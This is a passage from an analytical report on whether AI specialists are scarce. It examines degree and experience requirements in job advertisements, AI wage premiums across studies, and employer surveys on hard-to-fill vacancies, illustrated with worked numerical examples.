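Bone and colleagues take this as evidence of skills-based hiring, but experience explains part of the result. An employer who wants an engineer with ten years' experience may not mention a degree, while one who wants a new graduate will, and the senior job pays more. When the researchers compare jobs that ask for the same experience, the extra pay for a master's degree or a PhD partly returns. But this comparison also shrinks the sample from 25,286 AI-skill advertisements to 5,542, so the change in sample could explain some of the difference.

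Universities may explain part of the PhD figure. Bone and colleagues suggest that research posts hold down the pay of PhD holders in green jobs, which they also studied, because universities pay less than industry. The same could be true of AI, since education has one of the highest shares of advertisements asking for AI skills of any British industry.

Skills-based hiring may not be the reason that jobs advertised with and without a degree requirement pay about the same. If nearly everyone who gets an AI job has a degree, whether or not the advertisement mentions one, employers are hiring the same kind of people in both cases and would pay them similarly.

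### Testing the link with scarcity

Bone and colleagues tested whether demand for AI skills makes degrees matter less. They grouped the advertisements by occupation and year, across 26 occupations and six years, and estimated for each combination how much more a job paid if it asked for at least a bachelor's degree. They then checked whether this degree premium was smaller where a larger share of advertisements asked for AI skills.

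The degree premium was smaller on average where a larger share of advertisements asked for AI skills, with a coefficient of −30.85. Taken literally, if one more advertisement in every hundred asked for an AI skill, the premium would be lower by about 0.31. That is more than the entire premium in 23 of the 26 occupations, so the true effect is unlikely to be so large. The estimate is also very imprecise. It is based on 93 combinations of occupation and year and has a standard error of 18.53, which gives a 95% range from about −67 to +5, so the data are compatible with no link at all.

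Another weakness of the comparison between occupations is that scarcity may not explain the differences in degree premium. Science, research, engineering and technology professionals had the highest share of AI-skill advertisements, 2.4%, and a degree premium of about zero, while community and civil enforcement jobs had a share of 0.1% and a premium of 0.46. Most scientists have degrees whether or not the advertisement asks for one, so one can infer little about the job from the request. Fewer than 2% of enforcement advertisements ask for a degree, and those that do are probably for unusual, better-paid posts.

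A test of scarcity should track the same occupation over time and measure what happens when demand rises. Bone and colleagues tried this with changes over the previous two years and found no clear effect on the degree premium (coefficient −0.10, standard error 0.10). Even a clear effect would have been indirect evidence, because the premium measures the pay attached to degrees, not how often employers require them.

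### American advertisements

*By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025), published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, sorted US job advertisements by the minimum education they listed. It used a list of 349 AI skills.

| Minimum education | Share asking for an AI skill, 2024 |
|---|---|
| PhD or professional degree | 5.3% |
| Master's degree | 5.0% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.7% |
| Associate degree (usually two years) | 1.4% |
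| High school | 0.5% |

Demand for AI skills differs most between jobs that ask for an associate degree and those that ask for a bachelor's degree. Degrees above a bachelor's make little further difference. The figure for associate degrees nearly doubled in a year, from 0.8% in 2023, but most of the growth below bachelor's level was in computing and mathematical occupations. Seven groups of occupations combined fast growth with high demand for AI skills among workers with a bachelor's degree or more, while computing was the only such group for workers without one.

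In 2024, nearly 19% of public-sector advertisements for AI skills had a minimum education requirement below a bachelor's degree, compared with 9% in the private sector. Galeano and colleagues also found that advertisements requiring at least a bachelor's degree and those with a lower minimum shared six of their ten most requested AI skills. Some employers may therefore be demanding a degree for skills that others expect of people without one, although the same word in two advertisements can refer to very different levels of knowledge.

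*Degree Requirements are Dropping—But They're Still Higher for AI Jobs*, by Hatton and Milde, tracked degree requirements in American job advertisements from 2019 to 2025. In jobs that have traditionally needed a degree, the share of advertisements requiring one fell by about 14%. But in nearly every field, advertisements that asked for AI skills were more likely to require a degree than those that did not. Hatton and Milde work for Lightcast, which openly favours skills-based hiring, so this main finding goes against their employer's preference.

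Hatton and Milde's figures for computing fit the scarcity argument better than anything in the British study. Advertisements for AI engineers required degrees less often in 2025 than in 2019, with a clear decline since 2024. Over the same period, degree requirements rose in computing jobs that did not involve AI. Employers would behave like this if AI engineers were hard to find while other programmers were plentiful. But other differences between the two kinds of job may also have changed over those years, such as which companies were hiring and how senior the posts were, and Hatton and Milde say they cannot tell which explanation is right. They also suggest that some employers add AI to an old job description and leave the degree requirement unchanged.

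### What happens after employers drop a degree requirement

Firms may still hire a graduate when their advertisement doesn't mention a degree. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) checked how often this happens by comparing what American firms advertised with whom they hired. Their study, *Skills-Based Hiring*, was produced by the Burning Glass Institute (a non-profit that studies the labour market) and Harvard Business School.

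The researchers defined a role as one occupation at one employer, such as web developer at a particular bank. Among nearly 770,000 roles at large firms, they found about 27,000 for which employers dropped a degree requirement between 2014 and 2023. They then searched 65 million career histories for the people hired into these roles. They could see hiring both before and after the change for 11,332 roles, which they compared with similar roles at similar firms.

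On average, the share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by 3.5 percentage points. A firm that dropped the requirement and hired 100 people therefore took on three or four more non-graduates than it would have done otherwise. Since only about 3.6% of roles had dropped the requirement, the effect on the whole country was tiny:

0.036 × 0.035 × 77 million hires a year ≈ 97,000

That is about one hire in 800, and it assumes that smaller employers behave like the large ones in the sample.

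Firms varied widely around this average. In 37% of them, including Apple and Walmart, the share of non-graduates among new hires rose by nearly a fifth and stayed up. Another 18% hired more non-graduates at first and then went back to their old pattern. The remaining 45%, including Amazon and Oracle, changed their advertisements but not their hiring. Technology firms were overrepresented in this last group.

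Sigelman and colleagues attribute this to how managers hire. Managers under pressure to fill a post quickly compare applicants with each other as well as with the advertisement, and a degree is still an easy reason to prefer one applicant. The bank with 500 applicants would still do best by interviewing only graduates, even after it deleted the degree requirement from its advertisement.

Firms that changed only their advertisements had already been hiring slightly more non-graduates than other firms, so they may also have had few suitable ones left to find.

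The researchers did find a benefit for employers. Of the non-graduates hired into these roles, 58% were still with the firm two years later, compared with 48% of graduates. The non-graduates were earning about 25% more than before, and had fewer other jobs open to them if other firms still insisted on a degree, so their staying need not mean that they were better suited to the work.

The study covers jobs of all kinds, from construction manager to web developer, not AI jobs specifically, but its result allows a rough estimate for Britain. If the five-point fall in education requirements for AI jobs was entirely due to employers relaxing them, and the American average applies, then 5% of AI jobs would each be 3.5 percentage points more likely to go to a non-graduate. That is fewer than two extra non-graduates for every 1,000 people hired.

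### Research and engineering jobs at AI companies

Requirements also vary between jobs within AI. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) compares what leading AI employers ask for in different roles. Employers expect research scientists to know a field such as machine-learning theory or computer vision deeply and to produce original research. Research engineers often work beside them as equals and contribute ideas from the experiments they run. Applied scientists, as Amazon and Microsoft call them, turn research into products. Employers may accept equivalent experience in place of formal qualifications for this role, but they also want applied scientists to write code good enough to go into a product.

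The phrase "or equivalent experience" helps some people without a degree more than others, because the experience that counts is usually a job. An engineer who has spent eight years building recommendation systems for a shopping site can make a good case, but someone who learned the same methods from online courses probably cannot.

What an advertisement says about degrees may matter even less for research scientists. Applicants have to show original research, and people mostly learn to do research and publish their first papers during a doctorate. A company could remove "PhD" from the advertisement, still ask for original research, and receive applications from much the same people.

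### Fifteen skills instead of five

AI-skill advertisements in Bone and colleagues' data listed 15 to 16 skills on average, compared with about five for all jobs. Part of this gap comes from the method. An advertisement that lists 20 skills is more likely to include one from the AI list, and so count as an AI job, than one that lists three. Lightcast also treats "machine learning", "machine learning methods" and "machine learning algorithms" as three separate skills, although an employer who lists all three may mean the same thing by them.

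Long lists of skills can still exclude people, and may do so unequally. Suppose graduates have a 95% chance of having each skill on a list, and self-taught people have a 90% chance. For simplicity, suppose also that the skills are independent.

| What the employer insists on | Graduates who qualify | Self-taught applicants who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 of 5 skills | 77% | 59% |
| All 15 of 15 skills | 46% | 21% |
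| At least 12 of 15 skills | 99% | 94% |

When an advertisement asks for five skills, graduates are about 1.3 times as likely to qualify as self-taught applicants. When it asks for 15, they are more than twice as likely, even though the gap on any one skill is only five percentage points. A long list of skills can therefore have much the same effect as a degree requirement, even if the advertisement doesn't mention degrees.

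The last row shows that the length of the list matters less than how strictly the employer applies it. A manager who treats the list as a description of the ideal candidate and accepts 12 of the 15 skills excludes very few people, while software that rejects every application with a missing keyword excludes most. Applicants usually can't tell which will screen their application, so cautious ones may not apply.

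Some of the requirements are not technical. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 advertisements for machine-learning jobs from five continents. Two people and a language model labelled each advertisement, with disagreements settled by majority vote. Collaboration was requested in 88.6% of the advertisements and communication in 72.2%. An earlier study of AI jobs, which searched for keywords, found such skills in only about 20% of advertisements.

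The difference arises partly because employers often ask for skills indirectly. The word "communication" might not appear in an advertisement for someone who can explain solutions to non-technical colleagues. About a quarter of the communication requirements were indirect in this way. The word can also appear when the skill is not required, as in "communication protocols", which concern computers. Azamnouri and colleagues may have overcounted a little, because they assumed that any job with "manager" or "leader" in its title needed both skills.

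The researchers found no significant difference in this respect between advertisements for machine-learning jobs and 500 advertisements for other software engineers. Fewer than half of the advertisements that asked for communication specified with whom. This vagueness matters for applicants because it is harder to prepare for "strong communication skills" than for a test of Python, and an employer who has not decided what the phrase means will probably judge it by impression.

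### Years of experience

A bank that stops filtering applicants by degree needs another quick way to narrow them down. Years of experience are an obvious choice, since a recruiter can read them off a CV in seconds. This filter admits self-taught engineers who have already worked in AI but excludes those looking for a first job, however capable.

British employers do not seem to require a minimum number of years' experience more often for AI jobs than for others. When Bone and colleagues added years of experience to their analysis, 22% of the AI-skill advertisements that gave a salary remained in the sample, compared with 23% for other jobs, presumably because the rest did not specify a number of years. But an advertisement can demand experience without specifying years, as the London advertisement does when it asks for "demonstrable experience" in machine learning.

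Employers may be raising their requirements for technology jobs. Fierce Network's *New ICT jobs report reflects demand for more AI skills, experience* covers a study of 50 jobs in information and communications technology, 78% of which required AI skills. Employers were also asking for more years of experience, more so than in other industries. The reported explanation is that technical skills such as data analysis and machine learning take time to develop.

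Asking for years of experience is reasonable for skills that have existed for decades, but it works less well for generative AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so an employer who wanted five years' experience of building products with generative AI in 2026 would exclude almost everyone, including most people who are good at it. Employers who ask for general software experience instead avoid this problem, but they exclude some recent entrants who know the new tools well.

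Employers now ask even beginners for skills that people usually learn at work. PwC examined American advertisements that asked for no more than two years' experience and identified the skills that were new since 2019. It classed a new skill as traditionally senior if, in 2019, employers had often asked experienced workers for it but hardly ever asked beginners. In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the new skills were traditionally senior, compared with 7% in the least exposed quarter. These senior skills included people management, strategic decision-making and mentoring.

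"Exposed" here means that AI can do much of the work in a job, so the finding covers occupations such as law as well as computing. It does not show that employers of AI specialists in particular have raised their demands. It also does not show that beginners do senior work, since employers may just be describing the same tasks in grander words.

Applicants without work experience find it harder to demonstrate people management or "stakeholder management" than technical skills such as Python, which a person can learn alone at home. The hiring experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) found that recruiters may give some credit for AI skills even without a certificate.

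PwC also reports that among the most exposed occupations, advertisements for entry-level jobs that had taken on senior skills grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while those for other entry-level jobs fell by 10%. It presents this as a sign that the upgraded jobs are thriving. Some of the difference could come from PwC's method, which counted a skill as new only if it had more than ten mentions in an occupation's entry-level advertisements in 2025. An occupation with more advertisements passes that threshold more easily, so growing occupations would seem to have acquired more senior skills even if each employer asked for the same things as before.

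## What employers pay for AI skills and what pay says about scarcity

If employers are competing for too few AI specialists, pay should be high or rising. The AI wage premium is the percentage by which pay for jobs asking for AI skills exceeds pay for other jobs. Published estimates range from about 5% to 62%, mostly because studies compare different sets of jobs.

### The 62% premium

PwC splits the job advertisements in each sector into those that list at least one AI skill and those that list none, then compares their average advertised pay. The pay premium for AI skills averaged 61.9% across 16 sectors in 2025, up from 57% in the previous year's edition. The comparison is not between jobs in the same occupation, although PwC illustrates the premium with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. PwC notes that it does not adjust for education, experience or location.

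The premium was highest in consumer markets, at 118%, compared with 84% in technology, media and telecommunications, 53% in financial services and only 16% in government. The consumer-markets figure may partly reflect differences between jobs rather than the value of AI skills. A supermarket chain probably wants AI skills from analysts and engineers at head office, while most of its other advertisements are for cashiers and shelf-stackers. A head-office accountant with no AI skills would also earn far more than a cashier.

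Adjusting for such differences shrinks the premium. In an invented example, the average advertisement asking for AI skills offers $128,000 and the average for other jobs offers $80,000, a gap of 60%. The AI jobs cluster in places where every kind of job pays 10% more. They ask for more experience, which adds 15% to pay in any job, and their titles, such as software developer, pay 20% more than the average title whether or not the job requires AI skills. The table leaves the AI job unchanged and makes the other job more like it.

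| What the two jobs have in common | Pay without AI skills | Pay with AI skills | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | $80,000 | $128,000 | 60% |
| Location | $88,000 | $128,000 | 45% |
| Location and experience | $101,200 | $128,000 | 26% |
| Location, experience and job title | $121,440 | $128,000 | 5% |

A software developer who learned AI skills but kept the same job title and stayed in the same city could hope to earn about $6,600 more, rather than $48,000 more.

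The last row isn't always the best estimate, though. If learning AI lets a data analyst become a machine-learning engineer, most of the pay increase comes with the new title, and a comparison within titles leaves it out. Such a comparison can also be misleading for specialists, because nearly every machine-learning engineer needs AI skills, and an employer who advertises for one without listing any has probably just left them out of the ad.

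### Adjusted American estimates

*Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) found a premium of almost 30% by the end of 2025 in a random sample of ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. It adjusted for industry, state, education and experience, but not for the firm or job title, much like the third row of the table. Fortune (2025) reported a similar premium from Lightcast, 28% or nearly $18,000 a year, for non-technical jobs that ask for AI skills.

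Castaneda and colleagues estimate that AI skills carried a pay premium of about 25% up to 2022 and about 32% afterwards (coefficients of about 0.22 and 0.28). The premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms. Castaneda and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect what those firms usually hire for, since an AI job may differ more from the other jobs at a small firm than from those at a large one.

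The pay premium for AI skills is much smaller when the jobs compared are in the same firm or share a job title. *The demand for AI skills in the labor market* (Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, 2021) found a premium of 11% within the same firm and 5% within the same job title in American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019.

Those figures predate ChatGPT, but newer comparisons of the same kind also show small premiums. *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026), a paper by International Monetary Fund economists, used 53 million American job advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that stated pay. It compared advertisements placed by the same firm in the same year, adjusting for occupation, county and the number of skills listed. Skills for developing AI tools added about 9% to pay, and skills for using them about 4%. Limiting the comparison further to jobs with the same detailed combination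 of occupation, industry and county reduced the premiums to about 6% and 1.4%.

The gap between developers and users is useful because most other estimates combine them. If the premium reflects scarcity at all, the scarcity is mostly of people who can build AI. (The lists of skills differ, however. Koll and colleagues counted only skills that hardly appeared in advertisements in 2010 and 2011.)

### Advertised pay and actual pay

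Only about 36% of the advertisements in Castaneda and colleagues' sample stated a salary. The share was nearly the same for AI-skill advertisements as for others, but employers who publish salaries may pay differently from those who don't.

The mix of employers that publish pay has also changed. Koll and colleagues began their pay analysis in 2020 because new state pay transparency laws had greatly improved the data. If a company that always paid its AI engineers well must now publish their salaries, the measured premium rises even though no one is paid more.

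Many advertisements give a range, such as $120,000 to $200,000, and Koll and colleagues used the midpoint. When they kept only advertisements with a single figure, the premium for new skills of all kinds fell from 2.4% to 1.4%. Neither estimate includes any pay gained by negotiating. Advertised pay is still a reasonable guide to actual pay on average. Koll and colleagues cite research in which it closely tracked the pay of new hires in an official American household survey.

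A European survey in which workers reported their earnings avoids these problems. Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire (2025), in *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?*, used answers from 2021 in 29 countries. They defined AI programmers as people who had written code in the past month that used methods such as machine learning. AI programmers took home 4% to 8% more per hour than other programmers, depending on the adjustments, and 11% to 21% more than people with at least an upper secondary education who did not program.

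Other programmers also earned 6% to 14% more than non-programmers, so a good part of the AI programmers' advantage comes from being programmers.

The survey may have counted too many people as AI programmers. It classed 7.9% of workers with at least an upper secondary education as AI programmers, but only 1.5% of those interviewed by telephone. Pouliakas and colleagues treat 7.9% as an upper limit. If the group includes ordinary programmers who misunderstood the question, the true pay premium for building AI is probably larger than estimated.

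About 72% of the AI programmers received some performance-related pay, such as bonuses or stock options, compared with 46% of other programmers. Pouliakas and colleagues attribute about 15% of the pay gap between the two groups to this difference. An advertisement that gives only a basic salary would leave out performance-related pay.

### Remote work and leave

Employers can also compete for staff by offering better conditions. Castaneda and colleagues searched the job advertisements in their study for six benefits. Advertisements asking for AI skills were more likely than those for similar jobs to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture, and slightly less likely to mention paid leave or help with tuition fees. At the very large companies in the S&P 500 share index, AI-skill advertisements mentioned only an inclusive culture more often, which employers can advertise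 at no cost.

An earlier version of the study, summarised by the economics institute INET Oxford, reported larger differences, with AI jobs twice as likely to offer parental leave and almost three times as likely to offer remote work. Much of the difference in remote work reflects occupation, since programmers, unlike cooks, can work from home. Within computing and mathematical occupations, 19% of advertisements asking for AI skills offered remote work, compared with 16% of other advertisements.

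Job advertisements are also a poor guide to the benefits employers actually provide. Amazon mentioned paid leave in 3% of its AI-skill advertisements and 47% of its others, but its AI engineers presumably get paid leave too.

Castaneda and colleagues also tested whether employers offer benefits in place of higher pay. Since 2022 the AI wage premium has been much smaller for remote jobs than for others. They interpret this as substitution, but their coefficients could also be read another way. The table shows advertised pay relative to a job that involves neither AI skills nor remote work, after adjusting for the usual differences.

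| Job | Coefficient | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, no AI skills | 0.128 | 14% |
| AI skills, not remote | 0.299 | 35% |
| AI skills and remote | 0.299 + 0.128 − 0.132 = 0.295 | 34% |

AI jobs pay almost the same whether or not they are remote. The pay premium for AI skills is smaller among remote jobs because, among jobs that don't require those skills, remote ones pay more. So there is little sign here that AI specialists give up pay to work from home, though the remote jobs may be at richer firms. Castaneda and colleagues caution against treating these results as direct trade-offs.

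They also cite research in which American technology workers would have taken an average pay cut of 25% for remote or hybrid work. Such a worker would find a remote job much more attractive than an office job at the same salary. If employers use remote work to attract AI specialists, pay alone understates how hard they are competing.

### Pay at the top of the market

The sums that make the news usually involve very few people and are seldom plain salaries. Google's $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, for example, also paid for a technology licence, so dividing the price by the number of people hired would not show what any of them earned.

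Shares also make pay harder to interpret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on October 26, 2026, as a step towards selling shares to the public. A public sale could let some employees sell shares they have earned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

Suppose an engineer at such a company receives a salary plus $1 million in shares, spread over four years. The shares are worth $250,000 a year at the time of the offer. If the share price then quadruples, the engineer collects $1 million a year from them, although the employer never had to offer that much to hire anyone. Such large gains are plausible at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, attributes an accounting loss of about $80 billion to the rise in the company's stock,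 because Anthropic had to revalue notes linked to that stock.

The same filing helps to explain why an AI company might pay one researcher so much. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. A researcher whose ideas cut that spending by a thousandth would save $800 million. Paying such a person tens of millions could make sense even if thousands of competent machine-learning engineers were out of work, because most of them could not do what that researcher does.

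A few very large pay packages can also distort the average. CSET estimates that the United States has 519,000 AI development workers. If 100 of them each received an extra $100 million a year, average pay would rise by about $19,000, even though the rest received nothing extra. The median, which is the pay of the person in the middle, would not change. The median is therefore more useful to somebody deciding whether to retrain as a data engineer.

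### Other reasons for a premium

In the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026), an Oxford researcher presents the 23% British pay premium as the most visible effect of a global skills shortage. A shortage would raise pay, but AI jobs could pay more even without one.

The cost of training can sustain a pay premium for AI specialists indefinitely, even in a market where every employer can hire. Suppose a software developer who earns $80,000 a year would have to stop work for two years and pay $20,000 in fees to become an AI specialist, at a total cost of $180,000. Spread over a 30-year career at 5% interest, as with a mortgage, that comes to about $11,700 a year. The developer would need a premium of about 15% to break even.

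High living costs can have the same effect. California has 17% of American job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and employers in San Francisco have to pay more for all staff. Castaneda and colleagues adjusted for the state, but pay varies widely within California. Koll and colleagues adjusted for the county, which is one reason to give their smaller figures some weight.

The pay premium for AI skills may also partly reflect rich firms paying all their workers well. Alekseeva and colleagues found that demand for AI skills was higher at firms with more cash, a higher stock-market value and more spending on research. The firms with the highest demand also offered higher salaries for non-AI jobs. Koll and colleagues found that the premium for new skills of all kinds fell by about a third when they compared jobs within the same firm.

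Ability is the hardest explanation for higher AI pay to rule out. People who can learn to build neural networks might also have earned well as ordinary programmers. Job advertisements describe the job and not the person hired, so adjusting the advertisement data can't settle this. A better test would compare the same people's pay before and after they learned AI skills.

In the European survey, Pouliakas and colleagues found that women who programmed with AI earned 11% more than other women who programmed, while the premium for men was 4%. They suggest this is because women with AI skills are scarcer. But an employer who is short of AI programmers has no reason to pay a woman more than an equally good man, unless it particularly wants to hire women. It is at least as likely that experience or type of work differed more between the two groups of women than between the two groups of men.

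### Rising pay as evidence of scarcity

Training costs, living costs and ability change slowly, so they can explain a high pay premium more easily than one that rises within a few years. In Arrow's model, pay keeps rising as long as demand exceeds supply. Rising adjusted pay is therefore better evidence of scarcity than a high level of pay.

In the American figures, the coefficient rose from 0.22 to 0.28, which means that pay for AI-skill jobs rose by about 6% relative to comparable jobs. Over roughly the same period, the share of job advertisements that listed AI skills rose from between 1% and 1.5% to nearly 3.5%.

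A 6% rise is modest for such a large increase in demand. Perhaps many workers could learn the skills quickly, in which case there was little shortage. Or employers may have been slow to raise pay, which is how a shortage persists in Arrow's model. The figure may also understate the rise for people who build AI, if many of the newer advertisements asked for easier skills, such as using a chatbot.

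Some of the rise may not reflect scarcity. Castaneda and colleagues had pay data for about 11,000 job advertisements asking for AI skills from the five years to 2022 and 34,000 from the next three, and the later ones probably came from a different mix of employers. The premium also depends on pay in other jobs. If pay for comparable jobs falls from $104,000 to $100,000 while AI jobs still pay $130,000, the premium rises from 25% to 30%. Technology companies laid off many workers in 2022 and 2023, so pay in some comparable jobs may well have weakened.

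The British premium averaged 23%, but it moved the other way at first, falling between 2022 and 2023. This fits poorly with the claim of a global shortage, at least for those years. Castaneda and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the British study, say they do not observe scarcity directly.

Employers can also pay a small premium when AI workers are scarce. Government had the lowest premium of the main sectors in PwC's comparison, at 16%. Government departments may find AI staff easily and have no need to pay more, or salary scales may prevent them from paying more, in which case posts might stay empty for years.

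## What employers say about unfilled jobs and hiring plans

Employers can report directly in surveys whether they have trouble hiring, but few surveys cover AI specialists in particular. Most cover computing staff in general or vacancies of any kind, and some of the firms that run these surveys sell recruitment services.

### A survey of British AI employers

The British government commissioned Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025) because it considered existing estimates of the AI skills gap imprecise and outdated. The consultancy sent questions to 3,940 organisations and received 119 replies, a response rate of 3%. Two-thirds of those that replied develop AI products to sell, about four-fifths have fewer than 50 employees, and half are in London.

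Of the 119 organisations, 58% had advertised or otherwise tried to fill AI jobs in the previous two years. Thirty-five per cent found at least one vacancy hard to fill, compared with 69% in a similar survey in 2020.

The base for the 35% is unclear. The text refers to all organisations, but the chart gives a sample of 66, presumably the employers that had vacancies. If the base is 66, 35% means 23 employers. If it is all 119 organisations, 35% means 42 employers, or about 60% of those with vacancies, and difficulty may hardly have fallen since 2020. Neither number matches the 64 employers who, in the next question, gave reasons why their vacancies were hard to fill. The apparent halving is therefore weak evidence that hiring has become easier.

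In the survey, AI professionals accounted for 44% of the hard-to-fill vacancies and AI leaders for 42%. The other 14% were for people whose main work is not in AI or data. In interviews, several employers said they struggled to find people with practical experience, particularly for senior jobs such as designing a company's data systems.

The 64 employers could choose more than one of 15 reasons. The table shows nine of them.

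| Reason for difficulty | Employers |
|---|---|
| Lack of suitable candidates | 39 |
| Competition from other employers | 24 |
| Lack of work experience | 20 |
| Lack of technical skills or knowledge | 19 |
| Low pay, or candidates asking for too much | 16 |
| Visa requirements and difficulty recruiting from abroad | 15 |
| Too few candidates or applications | 13 |
| Lack of qualifications | 5 |
| Not offering training | 0 |

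The most common reason employers gave for unfilled jobs mostly restates the problem. Only a fifth said too few people applied, so most had applicants they didn't want or couldn't hire. No employer cited its own failure to offer training as a reason.

Very few employers blamed a lack of qualifications, but degrees may matter more to them than this suggests. An employer that filters applicants by degree would probably describe the result as a lack of suitable candidates.

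The share of employers blaming a lack of technical skills fell from 65% in 2020 to 30%. Gardiner & Theobald conclude that education for AI jobs has improved dramatically, but so few employers replied that the change could also reflect a different mix of firms. In their summary, they still warn of a critical skills gap, and 97% of respondents reported at least one gap in the AI labour market. That figure does not measure unfilled jobs, because employers can report a skills gap without having a vacancy.

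### One vacancy, four explanations

Suppose a bank advertises for a machine-learning engineer at £60,000 and lists 15 skills. It expects 100 applications and gets 40. Its software rejects 34 applicants because they lack at least one of the skills. The bank then takes seven weeks to arrange interviews, and three of the remaining six accept other jobs in the meantime. Of the three who are left, one does badly in the interview and two turn the bank down because its competitors pay £70,000. Four months after the advertisement appeared, the job is still unfilled.

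| What the bank could report | What happened | What might have filled the job |
|---|---|---|
| Too few applicants | 40 people applied instead of 100 | Advertising more widely |
| Applicants lack the skills | 34 lacked at least one listed skill | Accepting 12 of the 15 skills, or training someone |
| Pay is too low | Two people turned the job down | Offering £70,000 |
| Hiring is too slow | Three people took other jobs | Interviewing within two weeks |

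All four explanations are accurate, and the bank's answer may depend on who fills in the questionnaire. A recruiter who remembers past campaigns might report too few applicants, while the head of engineering, who saw only the rejected CVs, might report a lack of skills. If the going wage is £70,000, the vacancy is not evidence of a labour shortage. It would be if the bank had offered that wage, moved quickly, considered everyone who could do the work, and still found nobody.

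Gardiner & Theobald's list of reasons did not include slow hiring or excessive requirements, so an employer with either problem would have had to choose another reason, such as competition from other employers.

The length of time that vacancies stay open would be a more objective measure than employers' opinions. If the number of open vacancies is steady, the average is:

time to fill a job = open vacancies ÷ jobs filled per month

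A bank that usually has 12 AI vacancies open and fills four a month takes three months on average to fill each one. Britain's official vacancy survey doesn't provide the data to calculate this average for AI jobs. It asks businesses only how many vacancies they have on a given date, not which occupations they are for, according to *FOI reference* (2026), a reply from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to an information request. Even a reliable average would not show whether workers were scarce or hiring was slow, because if the bank spent seven weeks arranging interviews, those weeks would count too.

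### Computing staff in Europe

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms whether they had trouble filling vacancies for ICT (information and communications technology) specialists. This category includes people who develop, operate or maintain computer systems, most of whom do not build AI. Among firms with such vacancies in 2024, 57% had difficulty filling them, according to *IT sector in focus* (Hurley, Sostero and colleagues, 2026), a report for the EU agency Eurofound.

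The last part of that definition is often left out. Euronews (2025), for example, wrote that 57.5% of EU businesses could not recruit all the specialists they needed, although most businesses never try to recruit any. The Baltic Course's *Hard-to-fill ICT vacancies* (2019) reports that in 2017, 9% of all firms recruited or tried to recruit ICT specialists and 5% of all firms had trouble doing so, which was 53% of those that tried.

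A firm also counts as having difficulty if just one vacancy was hard to fill, which makes large firms look worse off. Suppose each vacancy has a 20% chance of being hard to fill. A firm with one vacancy then has a 20% chance of reporting difficulty, and a firm with ten has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Euronews reports that 68% of large firms had difficulty, compared with 53.4% of small ones. A gap like this could appear even if large firms filled each job as easily as small ones.

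Employers complained of difficulty hiring before the current demand for AI. According to The Nomad Today, 37% of recruiting firms had difficulties in 2013. The share peaked at about 58% in 2018 and was about the same in 2024, despite the arrival of generative AI in between.

Hurley and colleagues say that shortages are most acute in senior jobs and in AI, cybersecurity and cloud computing. They blame education and training, and rule out working conditions as a cause because ICT specialists report better pay and job quality than other workers. But above-average pay can still be too low to fill every job, and they also note that higher pay in other sectors and countries draws away some people with the right education.

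Hurley and colleagues also estimate that the EU will fall about 5 million short of its target of 20 million ICT specialists in 2030. The target is a policy goal, so the shortfall is not a count of unfilled jobs. Employers may not want to hire 20 million specialists at current pay.

The estimate of 5 million also looks optimistic. The report puts annual growth in IT employment at 7–8%, but its totals for ICT specialists, 5.6 million in 2011 and 10.3 million in 2024, imply less than 5% a year. Growth slowed to 2.6% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025*. At that rate the EU would have about 11.9 million in 2030, 8 million below its target. Growth may have slowed because employers could not find people or because they wanted fewer, and the number employed does not show which.

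### ManpowerGroup's figures

The most widely quoted survey, ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage Reaches Turning Point as AI Skills Claim Top Spot* (2026), covers every kind of job. It reports that 72% of 39,063 employers in 41 countries had difficulty filling jobs in October 2025. ManpowerGroup is paid to find and manage staff for other companies, so it benefits when employers believe workers are scarce.

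ManpowerGroup's *2026 U.S. Talent Shortage Survey* (2026) asked employers, "How much difficulty are you having filling roles?" This wording presumes some difficulty, which may encourage employers to report it. The answers varied little between industries, with 75% of employers in information and 74% in hospitality reporting difficulty. In a survey of American human resources staff by their professional association, SHRM (2026), 68% reported difficulty recruiting full-time employees.

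AI skills narrowly topped ManpowerGroup's list of skills that are hard to find. Worldwide, 20% of employers chose developing AI models and applications, 19% chose AI literacy, 19% chose engineering, and 18% chose sales and marketing. In the United States, AI literacy was among the five hardest skills to find, but AI development was not. ManpowerGroup's *UK Talent Shortage 2026* (2026) reports that the AI skill British employers struggled most to find was literacy and confidence in using AI in existing jobs, rather than technical skill, which is weak evidence that machine-learning engineers are scarce.

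The share of employers who report difficulty filling jobs has fallen slightly since 2023, while demand for AI skills has grown. In ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage* (2026), the share rose from 40% in 2016 to 77% in 2023, then fell every year to 72% in 2026.

How employers say they are responding to hiring difficulties is better evidence of scarcity than their complaints about them. Only 19% of employers worldwide said they were raising wages, while 27% said they were training their existing staff. This could mean that there is a real shortage, which employers are prolonging by raising pay slowly, as in Arrow's model. It could equally mean that an empty job doesn't cost them enough to justify higher pay. American employers could also say they were reducing or removing degree requirements, but no more than 27% of them chose any one response on their list.

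### Plans to employ fewer people

Fortune (2025) pointed out that employers were reporting these difficulties while hiring was slowing. Both can be true because the surveys count employers, not vacancies. A company that cuts its openings from 50 to five and struggles to fill one of those five still reports difficulty.

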